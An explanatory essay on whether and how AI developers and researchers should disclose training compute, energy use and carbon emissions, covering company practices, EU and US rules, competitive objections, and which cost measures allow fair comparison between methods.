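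For each Llama release, Meta has published the GPU-hours used in training, the type of chip and two emissions totals. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) ranks it as the most transparent developer on training emissions. The location-based total uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the computers are. The market-based total credits the company for renewable electricity it has bought, even if that power enters the grid elsewhere. For Llama 3.1, the location-based total is 11,390 tonnes and the market-based total is zero. The 11,390 tonnes is the sum for three Llama 3.1 models, the largest of which accounts for 8,930 tonnes, though *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* attributes it to the later Llama 3.3.

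Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. Its emissions figures are market-based, so they are not comparable with the location-based figures for Llama. Google gives no training figure for Gemini, and Wan and colleagues point out that totals cannot be calculated from per-prompt figures because most companies do not disclose how much people use their models.

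Users also cannot compare the energy use of one commercial model with another's. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (September 2026) reported that no AI company had published such a comparison. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, estimated from outside that the larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI used nearly four times as much energy on average as the smaller ones. Its chief executive invited the companies to correct the estimates with real data.

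Known training footprints vary widely. Luccioni and colleagues put training energy between 0.8 megawatt-hours, for a tiny version of OLMo, and 3,500, for Llama 4 Scout. The top of that range is too low, because Meta's card for the largest Llama 3.1 model lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours before cooling. That is about 50 times the 433 megawatt-hours BLOOM took, and training it emitted about 360 times as much carbon. Most of the emissions gap that energy use doesn't explain comes from the grid, since BLOOM's developers trained it in France on largely nuclear electricity.

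Disclosure is rare among smaller developers too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, added a field for emissions in 2022. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) report in *Hugging Carbon* that fewer than 0.2% of the site's repositories use it. Many repositories contain only copies or compressed versions of existing models, so the share among newly trained models is probably higher.

Wang and colleagues estimated the missing figures for the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads. They used developers' published emissions or energy figures where available. For the other models, they estimated the compute and converted it to carbon, filling gaps with patterns from better-documented models. Their total is about 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000. The Llama 3.1 figure equals almost a fifth of that. They call the total a conservative lower bound for open models. It excludes closed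 commercial models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation on them. Under Annex XI, this must include the computational resources used for training (the number of FLOP, for example), the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A company that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the compute used. The annex does not require companies to document carbon emissions or water use.

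Companies must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. The Act exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless they pose what it calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but they do not have to publish the compute or energy they used.

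Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Its documentation form has entries for training time, compute and energy. Signatories are "encouraged to consider" making documented information public, but need not do so. Wan and colleagues date the duties from 2 August 2025 and the penalties for ignoring them from 2 August 2026.

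Signing the Code shows little connection with openness about compute. When Wan and colleagues wrote, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed all of it and xAI had signed part. The six signatories other than IBM and Writer earned three compute points in total, while the five companies that had not signed earned nine, four of them from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Meta had not signed, yet it was the only large American technology company apart from IBM to disclose a training footprint. The researchers and companies compiled most of this information in May and June 2025, before the Code appeared, so the scores reflect the companies' earlier habits and cannot show what the Code will change.

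### What American law requires

No US federal law requires developers to publish the compute or energy used to train a model. A 2023 executive order came closest, requiring developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report to the government on their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The *Foundation Model Transparency Act*, a bill that drew on the transparency index, has not become law.

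California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, to publish safety information. They do not have to publish the number of operations, so the public learns at most that a model is above the threshold. Wang and colleagues mention another Californian measure, the 2025 bill AB 222, as a sign of progress on carbon accounting, but conclude that existing accounting rules still largely miss AI.

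Company-wide reporting does not fill the gap. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that Microsoft's corporate emissions reporting does not separate out AI services. Amazon's cloud division, however, has given customers emissions by service and region since April 2026, and Google's cloud division breaks them down by project. Developers who rent computers from either can therefore get at least some of the data for their own training runs, which weakens the excuse that only the supplier has it.

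### What could a rival learn from the number?

Anthropic withheld information on 27 of the 100 index questions, each time using the same sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google was more specific about compute, arguing that FLOP and parameter counts "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", especially alongside the model's design and a summary of its training data. It was also concerned that bad actors could use the figures to reverse-engineer its models.

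The arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose a company announces 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a single pass over its data. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that could mean a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens, or 400 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens, and a rival could not tell which from the total alone. If the rival learns either number from another source, it can work out the other. The EU's public data summaries make Google's worry more plausible, since they may give some indication of the dataset's size. The inference is less exact because the later stages of training do not follow this simple formula.

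A published total can help competitors even when it reveals nothing about a model's design. If two models perform equally well and one took a tenth of the compute, the developer of the other learns that a large saving is possible and worth looking for. Bachler wants the public to have this same information, so no choice of unit can inform readers without also informing competitors. A company could limit the competitive harm by publishing late or rounding to the nearest power of ten, but this would also make the figure less useful to readers.

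An AI developer's rivals already know a good deal about its computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers from outside. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. These totals don't show how much went into any one model, but competitors can probably estimate that better than the public can because they have their own experience of training. Publishing figures for each model would therefore give rivals less new information than everyone else.

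The burden of disclosure varies between companies. IBM estimates that its disclosed model cost $10 million to build, and Writer puts its own at $7–8 million. Both sell mainly to businesses, whose managers may want such details before they buy. Their openness shows that disclosure is practical, but not that it would be harmless for a company spending billions. Wan and colleagues found the least disclosure about the models thought to have used the most compute. Meta is a more relevant case because it competes directly with Google and has still published GPU-hours. But it released the Llama models for anyone to download, so their parameter counts were already public.

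Google's objection to environmental figures is harder to accept. It told Wan and colleagues that the industry has no standard method for reporting them, yet it published a training footprint for Gemma. A carbon figure alone also reveals little about compute. If a reader knows neither the energy used nor the location, the electricity's carbon intensity could be anywhere from 24 to 820 grams per kWh, a 34-fold range. An energy figure is much more revealing to anyone who knows the chip. Competitors can learn nothing about compute from a market-based total of zero, but it is no use to other readers either.

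Companies have also changed their minds about what they need to keep secret. One of the nine compute questions in the 2025 index asked how a company divides its compute among its teams, and Anthropic earned no point for it. In 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included figures on how it allocates compute by activity, which is different from reporting a total for each model. The company also plans to let outside evaluators check such measurements.

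### Is it enough to tell a regulator?

Reporting figures confidentially to a regulator almost completely answers the objection that disclosure would expose company secrets, provided that officials keep the figures safe. It also lets the regulator check whether a model has crossed a legal threshold, which outsiders cannot do reliably. But in the EU, companies only have to provide their documentation to the AI Office on request, so the office may not have a given figure unless it asks for it or the company is required to include it in a notification.

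Reporting compute only to regulators does much less for everyone else. Ritchie writes that hardly anyone outside the companies and "a handful of regulators" can tell where AI progress is coming from. Independent researchers cannot use figures in government files to check a company's efficiency claims, and customers cannot use them to choose between models. She argues that companies above the EU threshold could release their compute figures immediately, since they already have to calculate them.

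A regulator could publish totals for the industry, as CVPR does for its authors. This works well with thousands of papers but poorly with five leading developers, because each could subtract its own figure and learn roughly how much the other four had used in total.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest another compromise, designed to verify a slowdown in AI development. Each company would log the GPU-hours of every job in a private database and publish only how its compute divides between activities such as research and serving customers. They concede that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. The public would then have audited figures, but still wouldn't know how much compute was used for any particular model.

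## Why make disclosure routine?

Companies weigh disclosure against secrecy, and conference authors against the time it takes. Whether they should publish compute figures anyway depends on what others would gain. Advocates give several reasons for disclosure, and not all of them require the same figure.

### The cost of repeating the work

Readers who want to check a result by repeating the work need to know whether they have the resources to do so. That depends mainly on how much compute the work takes, which only the original researchers know, so they should publish the figure. *Please Report Your Compute* points out that rigorous papers already describe their data and model design precisely, and argues that they should report compute to the same standard.

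Training a model can take more compute than researchers who want to replicate it have. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) puts the training of RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, at around 25,000 GPU-hours, which is almost three years on a single GPU.

A reported compute figure is useful even when researchers release their code. A reader could run the code for ten minutes and extrapolate, but would first have to get it working, and the estimate would cover only one training run. Anyone who applies the method to new data also has to tune it, which means training repeatedly with different hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training starts.

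*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much computation it takes to match the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model. Researchers who choose settings at random should expect to need about 55 training runs, or 18 days on one GPU. A reader who timed a single run, which takes about eight hours, would underestimate the work 55-fold. BiDAF's developers may have needed fewer runs because they had better intuitions about the settings, but they didn't report how they tuned the model.

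Disclosure lets a reader with one GPU learn before starting that they cannot repeat a 25,000-hour run, though it does not reduce the compute required. It also lets reviewers know that few people will ever check the result.

### A better idea or a bigger budget?

Authors usually support a new method by showing that it scores higher than an older one. Scores also rise with compute, which allows larger models, more data and more tuning. If readers don't know how much compute each method used, they can't tell how much of the gain came from the new idea. Authors who claim that one method beats another should therefore report the compute used for both.

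Unequal budgets do not always invalidate a comparison. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the method with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, because more tuning would only have helped it. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. For example, researchers at DeepMind tried 1,500 settings for an LSTM, an older type of language model. A newer model tuned with only 50 trials could lose to that LSTM and still be the better design.

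Dodge and colleagues propose that researchers report expected validation performance, which is the expected best score from *n* tuning runs, measured on data set aside for choosing between settings. Researchers normally do many runs and publish only the best result. The scores from the other runs can show what a smaller budget would have achieved, without any further training.

Suppose a team runs four trials of each of two methods, with random settings. The steady method scores 70, 71, 72 and 73. The volatile method scores 55, 60, 70 and 80. The team would normally report only the best score for each, 73 and 80, and conclude that the volatile method is better.

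To estimate what two trials would have given, imagine drawing two of a method's four scores at random, where the same score can come up twice. There are 16 equally likely draws. The top score is the better of the two in seven of them, the second-highest in five, the third-highest in three and the lowest in one. For the volatile method, the expected best score is therefore:

(7 × 80 + 5 × 70 + 3 × 60 + 1 × 55) ÷ 16 = 71.6

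The same calculation gives 72.1 for the steady method. In general, for *B* scores sorted from the lowest, x₁, to the highest:

expected best of *n* trials = sum over *i* of xᵢ × [(*i*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the best of *n* draws is the *i*-th score.

| Tuning trials | Steady method | Volatile method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| 2 | 72.1 | 71.6 |
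| 3 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 76.2 |

A researcher who can run only one or two trials should choose the steady method, and one who can run more should choose the volatile one.

Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. On a task that sorts film reviews into five grades, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did better than a neural network for budgets of up to about ten trials, and worse beyond that. They also re-examined published advice to leave ELMo, a system that supplies ready-made representations of words, unchanged when using it for a new task. In their tests, this was right for budgets between about six hours and one day. With less than two hours, a simpler alternative did better, and with ten days, training ELMo further on the new task did better.

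Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) objected in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula's estimates are too low on average. In the example, it estimates 76.2 for four trials of the volatile method, although the best of the four scored 80. Drawing scores without repeats removes this bias and changes the answer in the example, where the expected best of two trials becomes 73.3 for the volatile method and 72.3 for the steady one. In one of their simulations, the biased formula picked the wrong model at budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

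In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge and colleagues accepted that their formula was biased but found that the unbiased one varied more from sample to sample. They ran 100 trials of each of two text classifiers and repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials. On these samples, the unbiased formula picked the wrong classifier more often. With all 100 trials, the two formulas gave very similar results. Authors can avoid the dispute by publishing the score of every trial, so that readers can apply the formula they prefer.

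A more basic objection, which *Show Your Work* concedes, is that equal budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison. Researchers have learned which settings suit popular methods, so ten trials of a familiar method may be worth more than ten trials of a new one. The formula also assumes that researchers choose settings at random, while many adjust them by hand. Dodge and colleagues therefore ask authors to report the experiments they ran rather than equalise budgets. This is a good answer because a reader who learns that one method had a hundred times as much tuning as its rival can discount the result, even without an exact correction.

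### Does measuring cost change behaviour?

*Green AI* argues that researchers have reason to use more compute to improve accuracy, because they compete on what papers and leaderboards measure, which is mostly accuracy and seldom compute use. Schwartz and colleagues call this practice Red AI. They argue that if papers also reported compute use, more efficient methods would earn credit and more researchers would work on them.

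They break down the cost of a result, R, as follows:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute needed to process one training example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of tuning experiments, which determines how many times the team trains the model. For a language model, E is about six FLOP per parameter for each token and D is the number of tokens, so E × D is the training compute for a single pass over the data. Multiplying by H gives a rough figure for development compute. The run in the earlier worked example took 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so training the model 20 times at full size would have taken 5 × 10²² FLOP.

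Schwartz and colleagues call the equation a simplification because it ignores repeated passes over the data and assumes that every experiment uses the same amount of compute. Most teams do much of their tuning on smaller models or shorter runs. Olmo 3 took 5.6 times as many GPU-hours in total as its final runs alone, which corresponds to an H of 5.6, though the team presumably ran far more than six experiments.

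Model size, training data and the number of experiments were all growing when *Green AI* appeared. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with about 350 million for Google's BERT-large. BERT-large trained on 3 billion word pieces and its successor XLNet on 32 billion. One Google team trained more than 12,800 networks to find better designs. Returns were shrinking, because each further step in accuracy required multiplying the data or the size of the model.

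Schwartz and colleagues read 60 papers from ACL, NeurIPS and CVPR to see what researchers were aiming for. Improving accuracy was a main claim in 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a gain in efficiency. These percentages are all multiples of five, so the sample was probably 20 papers per conference, too few for the differences between conferences to mean much. The overall preference for accuracy is clear, but the sample cannot show that researchers would change their aims if they had to report training compute and environmental impact.

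*Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (Kamatar, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of scientists who use supercomputers, with 316 responses. 73% knew how many node-hours their jobs used (a node is one machine in the cluster), but only 27% knew how much energy. 70% had tried to use fewer node-hours, and 30% had tried to use less energy. Node-hours count against each user's allocation, but energy usually does not.

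Ninety people then played a game in which they assigned computing jobs to four machines, with limited time and a limited allocation. One version charged for running time, a second did the same but showed the energy each job would use, and a third charged for energy.

| Version of the game | Average energy used | Average jobs completed | Energy per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for time | 3,262 kWh | 14.5 | 225 kWh |
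| Charge for time, energy displayed | 3,142 kWh | 14.9 | 211 kWh |
| Charge for energy | 1,928 kWh | 9.7 | 199 kWh |

Kamatar and colleagues report that showing players the energy used made no significant difference, while charging for it cut energy use by 40%. Most of that cut came from players doing a third less work, and energy per job fell by only about 12%. Charging did make players somewhat more efficient, since they used less energy than other players who completed the same number of jobs.

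The game had nothing at stake, and players saw their energy figures in private. Published figures might work differently because colleagues and reviewers see them. Other evidence on feedback is also weak. *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026), from a workshop on low-carbon computing, includes a proposal for a trial at several computing centres, because much of the existing research consists of short, small studies of people who probably already cared about the environment.

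Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, are more optimistic. They estimate that redundant compute would fall by 15–30% if developers reported the footprint of every model they adapt from an existing one, because others would avoid duplicating the work. With strong community norms, they expect a 30–50% reduction, which they compare to the effect of conference checklists on unreported experimental details. But the checklists changed what researchers wrote down, which is much easier to change than how much compute they use. Raza and colleagues also cite research that found voluntary carbon disclosure had little effect on companies' emissions.

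Some researchers have taken up the *Green AI* proposal. *HyperMixer* (2022), which introduced a less resource-intensive alternative to the transformer, reports E, D and H separately because a single total would be ambiguous, and uses expected validation performance for H. However, one paper doesn't establish a trend, and none of the evidence shows that publishing compute figures reduces the resources research uses. The game suggests that a number matters more when something depends on it, which for authors could be an award like CVPR's or credit from reviewers for a result that uses fewer resources but is no more accurate.

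### Who can take part?

Research that requires a lot of compute shuts out people who don't have it. Authors should report how much compute their research uses, because otherwise funders and conferences can't tell how many people are shut out or how much hardware they would need to take part.

Concern about exclusion is widespread in the field. In 2021 a working group of the Association for Computational Linguistics wrote in its *Efficient NLP policy document* that growing compute was excluding large parts of the community from experiments with the best models. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* (2026) adds that the concentration of compute affects which questions researchers ask and who helps to set the agenda. Schwartz and colleagues wanted an undergraduate with a laptop to be able to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.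 They contrast this with Grover, a 2019 language model from their own institute, which was trained for two weeks on 256 of Google's AI chips at an estimated cost of $25,000.

The main weakness of this argument is that published papers come only from people who took part. If every paper in an area used at least 64 GPUs, the figures would show how much compute researchers needed to take part, but not how many people that requirement had kept out. Readers would need other evidence for that, such as a survey of researchers or the data on rejected papers that CVPR collects. Even so, a government needs to know the compute requirement when it decides how much computing time to give universities.

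A team needs more compute than the final training run uses, because it must also run the experiments that lead to that run. Olmo 3's final runs accounted for 18% of the project's compute.

Disclosure could also hurt the people it is meant to help if reviewers dismiss papers that used little compute. Showing reviewers the figures only after they decide would reduce that risk, and readers could still see the figures in the published paper.

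### Are research emissions too small to matter?

Training AI models causes emissions that harm people who had no say in the research. Researchers therefore owe those people an account of the harm, which requires measuring the emissions and publishing the result. McGinness and colleagues want AI researchers to be as careful with carbon as medical researchers, who calculate in advance how many patients a trial needs so that they don't enrol more than necessary.

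The usual objection is that research emissions are negligible. Raza and colleagues, who aim to rebut this objection, present the case for it: data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, while transport causes about 23% of emissions and heavy industry about 30%. The first figure is a share of electricity and the other two are shares of emissions. Comparing shares of emissions throughout would strengthen the objection, because electricity is only one source of emissions and research is only part of what data centres do.

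The objection is correct for most papers. McGinness and colleagues emitted 2.49 kg for their study, while Llama 3.1's largest model emitted 8,930 tonnes, as much as about 3.6 million such studies. If each of the 5,285 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025 had emitted 720 kg, the figure for the worked example on a dirty grid, together they would have emitted about 3,800 tonnes, less than half as much as that one model. Among the ten well-known models Chiu plots, training emissions range from 0.65 tonnes for BERT to 8,930 for Llama 3.1. A few very large runs therefore probably account for most training emissions, so environmental accountability is a strong reason to disclose those runs but a weak reason to require a carbon figure in every paper. Chiu's proposal reflects this, starting with optional fields and ending with full reporting for large runs.

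Raza and colleagues argue that the compute used by many smaller projects can add up. They cite 146 documented models that developers adapted from a single family, using between one and 500 GPU-hours each, and estimate that such adaptations together use between 0.5 and 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours that went into the original Llama 3 models. But even at 500 GPU-hours each, 146 adaptations would use 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the original. Reaching half would take at least 7,700 adaptations of that size. There may be that many, since few developers document their adaptations, but the published figures don't show it.

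They also point to growing electricity use by data centres, which the International Energy Agency projects will rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kWh). However, much of that growth will come from people using AI products, so it is a stronger reason for companies to report than for authors.

People cannot know which runs are negligible until someone measures them. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* found that some papers had overestimated the cost and emissions of training by 100 to 100,000 times. If outsiders can be that wrong, developers who think their emissions are small have good reason to publish them.

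Carbon figures can also mislead about responsibility. Chiu calculates that 1,000 GPU-hours emit 6 kg in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia, so a student in Australia would appear about 30 times as wasteful as one in Quebec for identical work. Chiu therefore wants authors to report energy alongside carbon and recalculate their emissions for a common reference grid.

### Can efficiency increase total energy use?

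Some advocates hope that disclosure will make research more efficient and so reduce its emissions, but greater efficiency does not always lower emissions. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call the extra use that efficiency encourages a rebound effect, and they call it Jevons' paradox when total use rises.

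*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) says a direct rebound requires both improved efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people use considerably more of something when it becomes cheaper. If each task needs a tenth of the energy it did before, total energy use halves when people run five times as many tasks and doubles when they run 20 times as many.

AI efficiency has improved. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites Google's report that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 33 times less energy than a year earlier. Total energy use for those prompts would still have risen if the number of prompts had grown more than 33-fold. *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed sustainability reports from Google, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre company Equinix. All five described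 efficiency gains while continuing to expand, and none claimed that its total energy use would level off.

This does not establish a rebound, because energy use may have grown as AI became more useful, and would then have grown even more without the efficiency gains. Raza and colleagues accept that nobody can yet firmly show cause and effect. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review, found that research on such system-wide effects was limited and mostly conceptual. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* makes the opposite case, reporting that four good practices can cut training energy by up to 100 times and that overall energy use for machine learning held steady where developers followed them.

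Research groups may be especially prone to rebound. Many have a fixed number of GPUs that they keep busy, so a team that halves the GPU time an experiment needs will probably run twice as many experiments. This benefits the science but does not reduce emissions. A limit on energy use prevents this. In a simulation by Kamatar and colleagues, users with the same energy-based allocation completed 28% more work when they chose machines for efficiency rather than speed, but they could not exceed the allocation.

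The rebound argument weakens the claim that disclosure will reduce emissions, but it isn't a reason to disclose less. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, criticize the debate about AI and the environment for concentrating on direct impacts. Detecting a rebound requires data on total energy use over time as well as energy per task. Gujral and colleagues similarly distinguish relative reductions, such as less energy per query, from absolute ones. A single paper can report its own total, but only conferences, model-hosting websites, or companies can add the totals up.

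### Forecasting and regulation

*Please Report Your Compute* also argues for disclosure because training compute is one of the best predictors of how well a model performs. If researchers know how compute has grown and how performance depends on it, they can forecast what later models will be able to do and warn about new risks. Governments can use compute to trigger safety checks, because developers can estimate it before a model exists. Both uses depend on developers reporting it.

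The Perceptron, a simple neural network from 1958, took about 7 × 10⁵ FLOP to train, and *Please Report Your Compute* estimates up to 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Training compute doubled about every 20 months at first and about every six months once deep learning took off. Yet none of the prize-winning papers or honourable mentions from three large conferences in 2021 (ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) stated its compute unambiguously, for example in FLOP. The article does not report how many of these papers involved training a model, so some may have had no training compute to disclose.

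The article's test is strict, because a paper that reports its chips and training time but not its FLOP still fails. To estimate FLOP from those details, readers must guess utilisation, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that the guess could be wrong by a factor of 2.5. If compute doubles every six months, that error equals about eight months of growth, which matters little for a trend covering six decades. For forecasting, GPU-hours and the name of the chip are therefore nearly as good as FLOP.

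Regulation needs more precise figures, because rules set exact thresholds. If Meta had spent all its GPU-hours for Llama 4 on one model, estimates of that model's training compute would range from just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to just above it, so the GPU-hours alone would not show whether the model had crossed it.

Better methods reach the same performance with less compute, and researchers use compute figures to measure that progress. *Please Report Your Compute* cites a study that used them to estimate how much better methods had improved image classifiers. Critics can object that, as methods improve, a fixed compute threshold gradually misses capable models. A more practical problem is that the most powerful models come from companies that don't submit them to conferences. Disclosure rules for research papers would improve the historical record and the study of methods, but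 they would not supply the figures that forecasters most want.

### Which argument needs which number?

| Argument | Compute of the final run | Development compute | Energy or carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a result | Needed | Needed to apply the method to new data | Not needed |
| Interpreting a gain | Needed | Needed for both methods | Needed only for claims about energy |
| Incentives | Needed | Needed | Needed only if the aim is to save energy |
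| Access | Too low on its own | Needed | Not needed |
| Environmental accountability | Too low on its own | Needed | Needed |
| Forecasting and regulation | Needed | Useful | Not needed |

Of the reasons for disclosure, only environmental accountability always requires reporting energy or carbon. Chiu adds that a paper claiming to be "efficient" should also report energy, because FLOP do not translate directly into electricity use.

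Five of the six arguments require data on development compute, which conferences are least likely to obtain. Reporting only the final run could even weaken the incentive to do efficient research, because a team could train a final model with little compute after thousands of tuning runs, and its paper would look efficient.

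## Which measure of cost allows a fair comparison?

Several arguments for disclosure assume that readers can compare figures from different papers and learn which method is more efficient. Critics object that a published figure never reflects the method alone, since the hardware, the software and the local grid also affect it. If a table ranks papers by such a figure, a team can come out ahead because of where it works, and readers will credit its method. That can lead them to choose the wrong method, whereas without a figure they would at least know that they don't have the answer.

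The objection holds even when every figure is accurate. Suppose two teams train image classifiers to the same accuracy on the same type of chip, and each reports its final run.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 × 10²¹ FLOP | B |
| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 1,500 | A |
| Energy | 600 kWh | 750 kWh | A |
| Carbon as emitted (A's grid 400 g/kWh, B's grid 30 g/kWh) | 240 kg | 22.5 kg | B |
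| Carbon if both had used a 400 g/kWh grid | 240 kg | 300 kg | A |

B's team could truthfully announce that it halved the compute and cut emissions by 90%, while A's team could truthfully announce that it used a third fewer GPU-hours and a fifth less electricity.

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that researchers assume measures of cost rise and fall together, and so report only one or two of them. Authors can then misrepresent a method's efficiency, perhaps unknowingly, by choosing the measures that favour it.

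### What each measure mixes with the method

| Measure | Does not depend on | Depends on, besides the method | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Hardware, software, place | Little else, but it ignores how often the model uses each parameter | Will the model fit in memory? |
| FLOP | Hardware, place | How the authors count | How much arithmetic does the method need? |
| GPU-hours or running time | Place | Chip, number of chips, software, programming skill | How long will this take on my machines? |
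| Energy | Power stations | Chip, software, data centre | How much electricity did it use? |
| Money | Nothing | All of the above, and prices | Can I afford it? |
| Carbon | Nothing | All of the above except prices, plus the grid and the accounting method | How much did this run emit? |

Dehghani and colleagues consider the number of parameters the most misleading measure. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a token. In the paper's comparison, the version with the largest patches needs about an eightieth of the FLOP per image and runs 65 times faster than the version with the smallest, because it has far fewer tokens to process. Yet it has slightly more parameters, 95.3 million against 86.5 million. For mixture-of-experts models, the parameter count instead overstates the compute, because they have a great many parameters but use few of them at a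 time.

Researchers sometimes try to make a comparison fair by giving both models the same number of parameters or the same FLOP, but either choice can put one model at a disadvantage. ByT5, a language model that reads text byte by byte, does not need the large table of word pieces that other models store. That table accounts for many parameters but very little arithmetic, so enlarging the rest of the network to make up for the missing parameters made ByT5 much slower. The Perceiver IO paper compared a general-purpose model of 425 million parameters with a version of BERT that had been shrunk to 20 million parameters and six layers to equalise the FLOP, which left BERT too small for a fair test.

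Most researchers care about running time day to day, but it falls when a team adds more GPUs. GPU-hours only partly correct for this, because chips that work together spend some of their time waiting for one another. Training time also depends on when the researchers stop. Dehghani and colleagues warn that researchers can choose settings that make a model improve quickly and then level off early, at a lower final accuracy. A claim that a new method does almost as well as an old one in a fraction of the time is therefore weak unless someone has tuned the old method for speed too. In the example, B's team might have trained for an extra 500 GPU-hours to gain a little accuracy that A's team didn't pursue. The same caution applies to the FLOP and energy of a training run.

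*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the bill for rented hardware is proportional to training time. At $2 per GPU-hour, method A would cost $2,000 for 1,000 GPU-hours and method B would cost $3,000 for 1,500. If B's team had a contract at $1.20 per GPU-hour, B would cost $1,800 and become the cheaper method. Dollar cost is useful for planning this year's budget, but prices change too quickly for it to be much use in comparing methods.

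Electricity has the advantage that a kilowatt-hour is the same quantity everywhere, though the number a method needs still depends on the chip.

### Why FLOP does not determine time or energy

Authors can calculate FLOP without running the model, and the answer is the same for every chip, so FLOP seems the natural basis for comparing methods. Santosh, Baride and Rizk (2026), in *AI-CARE*, give a formula for energy that helps to explain why it often fails:

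energy = α × FLOP + β × memory accesses + static power × time

Here α is the energy per operation, β is the energy per memory access, and static power is what the chip draws regardless of its workload. A FLOP count covers only the first of the three terms.

The second term matters because a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and some model designs do little arithmetic on each number fetched. In *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026) trained seven image classifiers, three of which show the problem, for the same number of passes over the same 10,000 images on the same two Nvidia P100 GPUs.

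| Model | FLOP per image | Training time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8.7 billion | 2.8 hours | 0.83 kWh |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 8.9 billion | 10.6 hours | 2.58 kWh |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.7 billion | 9.1 hours | 3.03 kWh |

ConvNeXt-Tiny used 3.1 times as much energy as ViT-B/32 for almost the same number of FLOP. It also took longer than ViT-B/16, which does nearly four times as much arithmetic. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to ConvNeXt's depthwise convolutions, filters that process each channel of the image separately and keep the chip waiting for data. They ran each model only once, on a P100, an old chip whose slow memory probably exaggerates the effect. But Henderson and colleagues cite a similar case, in which operations of this type made up 3% of a network's arithmetic and took 83% of its training time.

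Time also depends on how much of the work a chip can do at once. GPUs are fast because they perform thousands of operations in parallel, but they can do this only when the operations don't depend on each other's results. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer vision transformer with a shallower, wider one that had roughly the same number of parameters and FLOP. The deeper model looked clearly better on accuracy for its FLOP, but its advantage was much less clear on speed, because its layers must run one after another.

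*Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) proposed a formula to correct FLOP for parallelism. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, tested it on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a much faster chip than the laptop GPU in the original study. They timed single layers, enlarging the filter while shrinking the image so that the FLOP stayed the same. The time would also have stayed the same if FLOP determined it, but it generally rose steeply with the size of the filter. Layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four also ran 17–20% faster than layers with slightly more or fewer channels. The corrected formula came within about 5% of the measured times in one experiment and underestimated them in most others, sometimes by half or more. Some of this error may come from details that the 2021 study left out and Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess.

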